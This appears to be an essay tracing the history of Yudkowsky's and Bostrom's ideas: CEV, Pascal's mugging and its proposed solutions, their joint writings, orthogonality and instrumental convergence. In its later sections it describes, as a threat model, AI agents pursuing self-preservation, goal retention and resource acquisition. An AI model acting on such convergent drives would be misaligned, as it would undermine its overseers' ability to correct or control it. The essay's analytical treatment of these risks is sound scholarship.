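An AI that does what is right resembles the one Yudkowsky wanted in 1998. By 2004 he thought that CEV would cover this case, because an extrapolated humanity would accept any moral argument so clear that anyone with an open mind must accept it. But this does not quite remove the difference between doing what is right and following CEV, because people might recognise that morality required them to give up the Milky Way and still, like Bostrom, prefer to keep it.

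Bostrom also considers simpler instructions, such as telling the AI to take the nicest action available. These work only if the AI understands what people mean by words like "nice" and wants to act on that meaning. Spelling this out leads him back to what people would choose if they were smarter and knew more, which is roughly CEV.

### Do human values cohere?

Several critics have doubted that an AI could find a single volition for humanity. Bostrom credits one version to a personal communication from Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who had worked with him at Oxford. On this version, mixing everyone's favourite flavours would probably not make a good meal, and the same might be true of mixing everyone's moral codes. Bostrom answers that CEV does not have to mix them. People with different favourite dishes can still agree that food should not be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning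 and leave the cooking to them.

In his 2005 critique, Hibbard objected that predicting humanity's future gives many possible futures with different probabilities, and that no single volition may hold across all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this. He thought the AI should not force people's wishes to agree, and he accepted "humanity does not want anything" as a possible result. He was willing to try more than one reasonable definition of "want", but if none worked, he thought the project should stop harmlessly.

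Hibbard saw that this would not be enough to keep people safe. If the Singularity Institute's AI shut itself down, a company or a government could still build a different one. He also thought the Institute was unlikely to finish first, and that the US government would take over its work if it did. As an example, he cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government had threatened Davida with prison. Yudkowsky's way of failing safely makes his own project less dangerous, but it does not protect people from other projects or prevent a government takeover.

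Some of Hibbard's other points are weaker. He complained that Yudkowsky imagined a "final" state of human history, but Yudkowsky doubted that people would use CEV forever and described it as a breathing space for them to grow up. Hibbard also cited Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The theorem does not rule out the particular proof the Institute wanted, that an AI would keep its goal. This objection also concerns the Institute's plans for building an AI more than CEV itself.

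Bostrom's point about starting from safe guesses partly answers Hibbard's earlier question about which values would guide an AI while it was still learning. But Bostrom assumes the AI can already make sensible guesses and wants to act on them, and Hibbard was asking how it would get to that stage.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) wrote five posts commenting on *Superintelligence*, the first of them about CEV. He suspected that even one person's values might contain a contradiction that no amount of thought could remove. He argued that nearly everyone would reject a future in which people lie in bed with electrodes giving them constant pleasure, because those people would have nothing to strive for. But people who strive for something must lack it, and a future in which they had it would be better. Repeating this step might lead back to the electrodes, in which case no future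 would be good enough.

Bostrom's reply about food does not answer Häggström, because it deals with disagreements between people and Häggström's contradiction is inside each person. But Häggström assumes that people who get what they want have less left to want. Someone who finishes writing a book can start another, and may value both the writing and the finished book. People would then have to balance achievement against striving, which may be difficult but is not a contradiction. Häggström was not sure how serious his example was, but he thought that if human values contained such a contradiction, it would threaten any long-term plan for humanity, not only CEV.

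Muehlhauser and Helm see some reason for optimism. They suggest that people choose inconsistently partly because the brain has several systems for valuing things, some of which repeat whatever worked before. The system behind deliberate planning may be more consistent, and an AI might be able to extrapolate from it. They call this only a preliminary step. They leave open how far different people's values would converge and whether small errors in the extrapolation would matter, and they single out "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable.

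### What became of the proposal?

Yudkowsky never meant CEV to be the main subject of discussion. In 2004 he thought that choosing a good goal for an AI was easier than designing any stable goal that would not lead it to wipe out humanity. He wrote that unless the design problem was solved, the designer's intentions would make no difference. He even tried to charge SL4's members for speculating about what CEV would decide, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the singularity.

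Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* later separated CEV as a goal for an AI from a theory about what "right" means. The entry is undated and appears on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. According to the theory, people who ask what is right are asking what their own way of making decisions would lead to if they knew more and improved it in other ways. Bostrom had said that CEV did not need such a theory, so someone could reject the theory and still want to build the AI.

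Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic about building it. In 2022 he wrote that CEV was far too complex a target for a first attempt at general AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and they call for an international ban on building one.

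## Who posed Pascal's mugging, and what did Bostrom's dialogue change?

Pascal's mugging is the only one of the five ideas that Bostrom did not use in some form in his 2003 paper. Yudkowsky introduced it four years later in an Overcoming Bias post called *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Bostrom commented under the post within days, and in 2009 he published a short dialogue with the same title in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. Yudkowsky's post came first, but Bostrom had already written about a very similar problem, and his footnote credits Yudkowsky only with the name.

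The name refers to Pascal's wager, an argument by the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. He reasoned that any chance of an infinite reward for believing in God outweighs every finite sacrifice that belief requires. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer because there are so many possible gods. One might be a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven, and if all the rewards are infinite, they can cancel out. He was more worried about finite rewards, which have definite sizes and need not cancel.

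### Payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink

Yudkowsky started from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, meaning the probability before any evidence. Each extra bit halves that probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

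This method counts only the length of the program. It ignores how long the program would run and how much memory it would need, and a very short program can produce a very large number. Yudkowsky showed how large with a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
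- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high

Even 3^^4, a tower of only four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits, too many for anyone to write out in a lifetime. Changing 3^^3 to 3^^4 adds hardly anything to the description. If it added ten bits, the probability would fall by a factor of 1,024, while the number of people at stake would rise from under eight trillion to 3^^4.

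In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. (*The Matrix* is a film about people who live in a computer simulation without knowing it.) Yudkowsky admits that these powers are much harder to specify in a program than in English. The program would have to describe an outer universe with enough computing power to run ours, and a stranger in contact with it. So the stranger's claim starts with an extremely low probability.

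Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a probability written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Even this is nowhere near low enough, because multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives more or less 3^^^^3. Anyone who maximises expected utility and values each life equally should apparently hand over the five dollars.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. But he could not say which rule he was using when he refused, and this worried him because of AI. An AI that really worked by Solomonoff induction would lack the human instinct to dismiss the mugger and would act on whatever the calculation produced. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, the AI might give more weight to a minute chance of affecting 3^^^^3 lives than to the whole earth.

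He considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that needs a lot of time or memory to compute. That would solve the problem, but he called it a hack and asked whether such hypotheses are less likely to be true. The same rule might lead someone to conclude that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory.

He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. He still had no satisfactory answer, so he asked any analytic philosophers who read Overcoming Bias.

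### Bostrom's earlier version

Bostrom was one of the philosophers who replied, saying that he had a paper exploring the problem "in a somewhat more general way" and recommending section 6.3. He also discussed a solution from another commenter, Wei Dai, who proposed giving people less moral weight the more information it takes to pick them out. Bostrom said he had not considered this, and raised a difficulty. If a simple universe contains two very similar observers, each may have a probability of one half of being you, but surely each counts morally as one whole person.

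The paper was *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011). Bostrom had put a version online as early as 2003 and revised it several times before a journal published it. The relevant discussion is in section 4.3 of the published text, so he had probably reorganised the paper since 2007 and may have changed the wording too.

Its main subject is the problem that an infinite universe poses for the many moral theories that add up all the good and bad in the world. If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, nothing anyone does can change the totals, and these theories seem to imply that it doesn't matter what we do. Bostrom examines several repairs. Under one of them, the "extended decision rule", people should maximise the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and consider finite values only to break a tie.

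Even the smallest change in those probabilities then outweighs any finite good or harm. Bostrom imagines an act that makes an infinite good 0.00000000000001% more likely but is certain to destroy a million human species. Someone following the rule would have to do it. He calls this the "fanaticism problem".

He then points out that something similar can happen with finite values. Suppose an otherwise bad action offers a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe for x people. If x is large enough, that chance outweighs everything else at stake. With ten trillion people, for example, the expected number saved is ten million.

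Bostrom also rejects the argument that infinite goods and bads cancel because, for every strange scenario in which an act leads to an infinite good, there is an equally likely one in which it leads to an infinite bad. He replies that the probabilities would have to match perfectly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". Since they depend on analogies, hunches and what various authorities say, he thinks it would be almost miraculous if they always did. Yudkowsky made the same reply to people who proposed cancellation in the 2007 comments.

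This contains most of Pascal's mugging, though there is no mugger. It also gives no reason to think that the probability will not shrink as the stakes rise. Bostrom holds the probability at one in a million while x grows, and he notes that in practice the chance of achieving some vast finite good is often too small to justify a great sacrifice. Yudkowsky supplied such a reason, at least for anyone who derives their probabilities from program length.

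Bostrom's comment shows that he thought the paper already covered the problem, though the text published in 2011 doesn't prove that he had written the passage about finite values before October 2007. There is no sign that either man got the problem from the other. The general worry was obvious to anyone who took both expected utility and enormous futures seriously.

### The dialogue in *Analysis*

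Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story in three pages. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet, but has forgotten to bring a gun. So he offers to come to Pascal's house tomorrow with double the wallet's value if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times its value.

The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal suggests one in 1,000. The mugger then offers to pay back 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, so he is now promising 20,000 livres, and a one-in-1,000 chance of that is worth 20. But Pascal replies that he gave the figure of one in 1,000 for a much smaller promise. He thinks it far less likely that the mugger would pay 20,000 livres, or even has that much money.

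The mugger then offers utility instead of money. He says he has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and that Pascal's utility is the sum of his happy days. Pascal agrees, and adds that his utility has no upper limit and that he rejects risk aversion and valuing later days less than earlier ones. The mugger says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can use magic to give Pascal any finite amount of utility.

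Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair deal, because a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of them is also worth 1 Util. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 Utils, or 99 after subtracting the 1 Util Pascal gives up.

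Pascal can find no mistake in the mugger's reasoning. He admits that recent criticism of his wager has added to his doubts about the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite. Pascal hands over his wallet. Bostrom doesn't say whether Pascal went wrong, or where.

### What the changes did to the problem

Bostrom kept a mugger who claims magic powers and wants a small sum of money, but replaced the threat with a promise. This removes the natural answer, given by several of Yudkowsky's commenters, that people who give in to threats will only receive more of them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on LessWrong, argues that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail answers Yudkowsky's version but not Bostrom's, whose mugger offers what looks like a good trade.

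That is probably too hasty a judgement of Yudkowsky's version. Someone who maximises expected utility must first decide whether to adopt the policy, and the chance that a threat to 3^^^^3 people is real would count in that decision too. But the promise makes it clearer that the difficulty lies in the probabilities and not in how to deal with blackmailers.

Bostrom also replaced Yudkowsky's threat to other people with an offer to Pascal of a longer happy life. Readers can feel the force of this offer without holding any view about ethics, but they can also refuse it more easily. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom had observed that people can answer Pascal's wager by saying that they don't want heaven infinitely much. Similarly, someone might not want a quadrillion happy days a quadrillion times as much as one. A moral theory that adds up the value of separate lives does not allow that answer.

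Bostrom's dialogue also omits the AI and Solomonoff induction. Pascal is a human who gives his own estimate of the odds, and nobody asks how he arrived at it. This makes the problem easy to follow for philosophers who have never heard of program length, but it leaves out Yudkowsky's explanation of why a careful reasoner might be stuck with a probability that is too high.

Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) that Bostrom's number was too small. It was 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, and Yudkowsky was willing to say that a random person's chance of having such powers was lower than 1 in 10¹⁸. He would have refused even an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 1 in a googol, and a full description of the mugger and his universe would surely take more. The problem he had in mind needs a number like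 a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), because no one could plausibly say that the mugger's story takes a googol bits to describe.

He blamed himself for not having made this clear in 2007. He also thought the real problem was worse than losing five dollars. An agent calculates the expected utility of an action by adding up the contributions of all the possible outcomes. If the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the later terms keep getting bigger and the sum never converges. The agent then can't compare actions, even if it never meets a mugger.

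The complaint fairly describes what Yudkowsky had meant. It is less damaging to the dialogue, because Bostrom's mugger does not need enormous numbers. He gets Pascal to state a probability first, then names a reward large enough to outweigh it. If Pascal had said one in a googol, the mugger could have promised a hundred googols of happy days. The dialogue depends on Pascal's willingness to give one probability that covers every possible promise, and critics later attacked that step.

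### What the footnote credits

The article's only footnote begins, "Related scenarios have recently been discussed informally among various people." Bostrom then writes that Yudkowsky "named the problem" in a post on Overcoming Bias, and gives the post's address. He ends by thanking the philosophers Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache for comments.

Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name but does not say who thought of the problem or who supplied the example. Yudkowsky's post also contains the mugger, the small demand, the magic powers and the vast but finite stakes, all of which Bostrom used. A reader who did not look up the post might assume that Yudkowsky had only named a problem other people were already discussing.

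Nothing in the footnote is false. Yudkowsky mentions the conversations of 2006, and dozens of people had discussed the problem under his post. There may have been conversations in Oxford as well. Bostrom doesn't claim the problem for himself either, since the article never mentions *Infinite Ethics*. He had written about the general problem independently, so he probably thought it belonged to no one in particular and that only the name was clearly Yudkowsky's. That is reasonable for the problem, but Yudkowsky also deserved credit for the mugger.

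Yudkowsky's later account largely agrees with the footnote on the name. In 2013 he wrote that he had "coined the term" in late 2007 for a problem that seemed to him to arise from combining standard ways of forming beliefs and making decisions. But he misremembered his example, writing that the mugger had offered to save 3^^^^3 people in return for five dollars. In the 2007 version, the mugger threatened to kill them. By 2013 Bostrom's version, in which the mugger makes a promise, had been in print for almost four years. Yudkowsky may have mixed up the two, or he may have preferred an offer to a threat and forgotten that he had made the change.

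### Limits on value and on small probabilities

One way to escape the mugger is to deny that value can grow without limit. A commenter in 2007 said de Blanc held that any consistent utility function must have an upper bound. Another commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, showed that an unbounded function can easily be turned into a bounded one by replacing each outcome's value f with f/(f + 1), which increases with f but never reaches 1.

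Under this formula, one happy day is worth 1/2 and 1,000 quadrillion happy days are worth just under 1. The mugger's reward is therefore less than twice as good as a single happy day, and at odds of one in 10 quadrillion Pascal should keep his wallet. Bostrom rules out this answer by having Pascal say at the start that his utility is unbounded.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern.net, illustrates a drawback of the bound by imagining an immortal agent that reaches its limit after a million years and then has no reason to do anything more, even eat. Krishnaswami's formula avoids this because more is always slightly better. But it gives 1,000 happy days a value of about 0.999 and a million days about 0.999999, so the other 999,000 days add almost nothing. A person might accept that about their own life, but it is much harder to accept if the numbers stand for other people's lives.

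Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. Bostrom considers this in *Infinite Ethics* and finds it hard to set the threshold. If people ignore everything less likely than an infinite universe, they will also ignore the chance of a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, which is smaller. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a simpler example, in which someone treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. They will accept a bet on a 20-sided die that wins them a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and loses them everything they own on a 20. The same problem arises at any lower threshold if the die has more sides.

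### Should trust fall as the promise grows?

Peter Baumann's reply, *Counting on numbers* (2009), appeared directly after the dialogue in the same issue of *Analysis*. It describes a game in which two players each name a number and the player who goes second wins by naming the higher one. Few people would agree to go first. In a slightly different game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since m only has to be higher than n.

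Pascal plays the same game with the mugger, naming odds of one in n before the mugger promises m days. Baumann thinks Pascal should not have agreed to this, because the chance that the mugger will keep his word depends on what he has promised. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann calls a probability that is independent of the promise "extremely implausible". Pascal had known this earlier, when he trusted a promise of 20,000 livres less than a promise of 100. He went wrong when he let the mugger ask about every promise at once.

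This explains well how the trick works, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose Pascal gives some probability, however small, to the claim that the mugger can and will deliver any finite number of happy days. Then the probability that he will deliver any particular number can't be lower than that. So Pascal must either be certain that nobody has such powers, or treat the size of the promise as further evidence that the mugger is lying. Treating it as evidence has some merit, because a liar can easily name a huge number. But a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension could name one just as easily, so it isn't clear that Pascal's trust should keep falling indefinitely as the promise grows.

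Pascal's trust would also have to fall fast enough as the promised reward grew. If it fell only with the square root of the number of days promised, he would give a promise of 10¹⁸ days a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept, and his expected gain would be a billion days. To be safe, he must lower the probability at least in proportion to the increase in the reward.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability that the mugger will pay should shrink exactly in proportion to the reward he promises. If it shrank faster, Pascal might refuse a $20 deal but accept the same deal split into 2,000 deals for a penny each. This argument is not very convincing, because the mugger in the example announces all 2,000 deals beforehand, and Pascal could treat them as one.

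Yudkowsky had already met a similar proposal in 2007, when a commenter suggested that claims become less likely the more harm they involve. He answered that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. They could not treat the number of people who would die as a reason to think it improbable, since the death toll doesn't affect the physics. That is right about physical events like the one the physicists were studying, but Pascal has only a stranger's word, which may well become less reliable as the stranger's claims get wilder.

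Baumann's reply therefore works better against Bostrom's dialogue than against Yudkowsky's post. In the dialogue, Pascal's odds are his own opinion, so he can revise them. In the post, the probability comes from a fixed procedure that accounts for the size of the promise only through the few bits needed to describe it. Someone who wants the probability to fall faster as the promise grows has to explain what is wrong with the procedure.

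### Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote for Overcoming Bias, offered such an explanation in the original comments. *Pascal's mugging*, an online reference article, dates his comment to 21 October 2007. He suggested that a world in which many people suffer need not be improbable in itself, but that it is improbable that their suffering depends on what "any random person claims to be able to effect".

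Yudkowsky did not see the point until another commenter said it was provable, and then replied "Aha!" If 3^^^^3 people exist, at most a few of them can have sole control over the others' lives. So before looking at any evidence, each person should put the chance of controlling the fate of X others at roughly 1 in X. The expected number of lives at stake is then X × 1/X, or about one, however large a number the mugger names.

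An early objection to this argument was that the mugger could threaten to create a vast factory farm of pigs instead of killing people. If the argument is about how likely you are to be one kind of thinking observer rather than another, the pigs may not count in it, but their suffering still matters. Bostrom's version could raise the same difficulty, because its mugger promises a great many days of life to one man.

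By 2013 Yudkowsky had called Hanson's idea a "leverage penalty" and extended it from people to any point in a chain of causes. Very few such points can control an enormous number of others. This might resolve the case of the pigs, and perhaps Pascal's too, since only a few of his quintillion happy days could determine all the rest.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky worries that the penalty is too strong. His Muggle, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels, refuses to pay a mugger who promises to save a googolplex lives, because he assigns the promise a prior probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to show that he is serious. The Muggle still refuses, because overcoming that prior would take about a googol bits of evidence, and his eyes supply roughly a million bits a second.

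A few days later a colleague shows the same man some simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. He rejects them as well, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive now could affect them all.

Yudkowsky then found a partial reply. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability rises from 1 in X to a billion in X, and the expected number of lives saved rises to a billion. A consistent person would hand over the five dollars after all. The weight they give the offer depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the size of X.

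He was still uneasy about someone who pays the mugger while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. He thought that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original estimate had been a mistake and ask the mugger how to make better ones. But the mugger would have to actually open the sky, because being asked to imagine it was not enough.

The penalty also can't replace the older penalty for complexity. Saving one expected life for five dollars would be a bargain, and the mugger could offer X + 1 lives, then X + 2, and so on, each adding another expected life, so the total would again grow without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the two penalties, so that longer descriptions still lower the probability. He called this his best current idea, but described the problem as "semi-open" and then changed that to "wide-open".

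*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary projects. Anything humanity does about global warming may affect trillions of future people, so we should apparently start by putting our chance of making a difference at one in trillions. Yudkowsky's discussion of evidence answers most of this objection, because it takes only about 40 bits of evidence to overcome odds of one in a trillion.

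He made the same point about reducing existential risk. If the reachable universe could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior chance of being among the early humans who decide its future is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and looking around at life on Earth supplies far more. He regretted coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people had begun to use it for any charity with high stakes, even when its chance of success was not especially small.

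Some philosophers use the word "dogmatic" for the view that we should be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this view as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but concedes that some long-shot gambles would still be worth taking even if we assigned lower probabilities to huge payoffs.

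### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, return to the old answer that there are many possible gods. They call Yudkowsky's post the original formulation, but they continue Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal behaves as if he had learned from Baumann's game. He refuses to assign the same probability to every promise and offers a formula instead. The chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so the expected reward is always less than a millionth of a day.

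The mugger then calls in his Boss, who says that whenever the mugger promises x days, another 2ˣ people like him will silently promise the same. Pascal adds up the expected rewards and finds that the sum is no longer finite. He then chooses a formula that falls even faster, but the mugger points out that Pascal has no reason for the new formula except that it lets him keep his wallet.

A stranger then asks Pascal what might happen if he refuses. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. This sounds absurd, but so does the mugger's story. According to Hiller and Hasan, the mugger tricks Pascal into thinking about the remote rewards for paying and forgetting the equally remote rewards for refusing. Once Pascal considers both, he has no reason to think either choice is worth more.

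They want Pascal to ignore a small probability only when a matching chance that the opposite choice would have the same effect cancels it out. A single car journey has only a slight chance of making climate change worse, but staying at home has no matching chance of doing the same harm, so the journey's risk still counts.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both rejected this kind of answer because the two sides would have to balance exactly. When the stakes are large enough, even a slight imbalance would decide the matter, and the mugger's promise to pay could create one. Hiller and Hasan reply that the promise may count against him. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet, while a swindler would, so the request makes it less likely that he has the powers.

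This is a good reason not to believe the mugger, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal. If his request makes the reward less likely, the balance favours refusing. Pascal would then be right to keep his wallet, but his decision would still depend on a tiny difference between fantastic possibilities. Yudkowsky's original worry was about an AI that makes all its decisions that way, and it would apply even if the AI never paid a mugger.

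## What did the joint publications and Superintelligence keep, rename and credit?

Bostrom co-edited an academic book that included two chapters by Yudkowsky a year before he published his dialogue about the mugger. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collected essays on dangers to the whole world, from the long-term fate of the Earth to the misuse of new technologies. The project began in 2004, while Milan Cirkovic, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, was staying in Oxford. AI was still an odd subject for an Oxford University Press book. In his foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees gave AI a few lines and asked readers to keep their minds open, "or at least ajar", to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

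One of Yudkowsky's chapters is about cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes people make when they judge risks. The other, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), is 38 pages long and, of the five ideas, deals mainly with Friendly AI. In a draft dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) writes "friendly AI" without the capital and starts with why people misjudge AI, whereas *Creating Friendly AI* had been mostly about design. He thinks having no method for building a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, as long as people know they have none. The danger he sees is that researchers will keep adding algorithms until something works, without understanding why, and still believe that it will be friendly.

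He compares this with civil engineering. An engineer only has to design one bridge that she understands well enough to say it will hold a 30-ton vehicle. She doesn't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure would. Similarly, someone might build a particular AI and know what it wants, even though nobody can say what AIs in general will want.

Yudkowsky writes that he had to rely on his own analysis because, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He evidently didn't consider Bostrom's six-page 2003 paper a major work. He thanked Bostrom for comments on the chapter, so Bostrom had probably read it with some care.

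Yudkowsky also thanked Hibbard, whom he criticises in section 6.2. Hibbard had complained in June 2006 that this section quoted his 2001 plan to make a superintelligent machine value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published the comment Yudkowsky wanted to quote. He promised a footnote pointing readers to Hibbard's objection and his own answer.

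The chapter also brought part of the 2001 theory to a much larger audience through the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In their summary of the chapter, quoted in the archived Wikipedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, designers should build in friendliness from the start but also expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change over time. This is close to the part of Friendly AI that Bostrom had left out in 2003.

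### The chapter they wrote together

Bostrom and Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a joint chapter in 2011, and the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* published the chapter in 2014. MIRI's copy has the charity's new name on the first page, but the note about the authors still lists Yudkowsky's affiliation as the Singularity Institute.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses none of the five names. Much of the chapter is about other problems. In one example, a bank's algorithm turns down black applicants although it cannot see anyone's race. In another, a conscious program that runs much faster than a human brain commits a crime, and a court must decide whether to measure its four-year prison sentence in the program's subjective time or in ordinary time.

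Two of the older arguments do appear in the last part, on superintelligence. One is that an agent will want to keep its goals. Gandhi is again the example, this time refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had each defended this argument years earlier, but the joint chapter instead cites Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who published a paper on the "basic drives" of AI systems in 2008.

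In the other argument, Archimedes builds a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, and it goes on accepting slavery. Random changes to its values would not help, since most would be foolish. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what strategy we would want Archimedes to follow if we couldn't tell him what he was getting wrong. They think we are in the same position relative to the future, and that an AI would need to tell moral progress from mere change.

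Yudkowsky had proposed CEV as an answer to almost exactly this question. The chapter leaves the question unanswered and doesn't mention CEV or any other procedure. It does rule out inventing a "super" version of whatever our civilisation now considers ethical.

Elsewhere, the chapter cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for three ways of picturing a mind smarter than ours, as a brilliant individual, a civilisation from the future, or a species with a different kind of brain. It cites Bostrom for the definition of existential risk and for "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate futures that would make a good film. But both men are credited with the whole chapter, so readers can't tell from the text who contributed the uncited arguments.

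### How Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom wrote his next paper on the subject, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), alone. In it, he gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that he and Yudkowsky had both illustrated with paperclips in 2003. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, almost every point would represent a possible agent.

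He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that could change itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know and acquire no new goals from it.

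The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation its new beliefs produced. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because such a man could still be superb at planning, and a machine's power would come from its skill at planning.

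Neither the 2003 paper nor Yudkowsky's early posts about paperclips contained any of this defence. The idea itself was older, since Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that a superintelligence might recognise the good and have no motive to do it. So the orthogonality thesis gave a new name and a much sharper statement to something both men already believed. It is also weaker than it may sound, because Bostrom says in a note that it concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He refers readers to papers by Yudkowsky and by Daniel Dewey on that difficulty.

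The paper gives credit unevenly. Bostrom quotes a long passage from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter to show how people project human motives onto other minds. In it, Yudkowsky describes old science fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. He says the artist found the woman attractive and forgot to ask what an insect would want. Bostrom names Yudkowsky and calls his illustration of the mistake "nice".

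A page earlier, Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which humans form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, he writes, but in that space they are close neighbours. Yudkowsky's draft contains a very similar map, which puts all humans inside a tiny circle in one corner. Bostrom gives no source for his version. He may have thought he didn't need one, since the joint chapter already described AI as a design space much larger than the space of human minds.

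The paper gives no source for the paperclips either. They appear in a list of goals an AI might have, along with counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. The paper does not discuss Friendly AI or the AI box. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, but not Yudkowsky.

### What the paperclips do in the argument

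In 2003 Bostrom used the paperclip example to show that an AI could have a worthless goal. By 2012 he was also using it to show that such a goal would be dangerous even if it sounded modest.

This depends on his other thesis, instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credits Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" on the subject and says that the underlying idea is the same. He objects mainly to the word "drive". He points out that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

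So this thesis openly renames and develops Omohundro's idea. It also revises the argument of 2003 that an agent will keep its top goal. Bostrom now gives four kinds of case in which an agent might deliberately change it:

- Others can see its goals, and will only make a deal with an agent that really values keeping its promises.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
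- One of its goals is to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, so it is cheaper to delete that part.

In the notes to this list he cites manuscripts by Carl Shulman and Peter de Blanc that the Singularity Institute had put online. He therefore credited the Institute's researchers for fairly small refinements but credited no one for the paperclip example.

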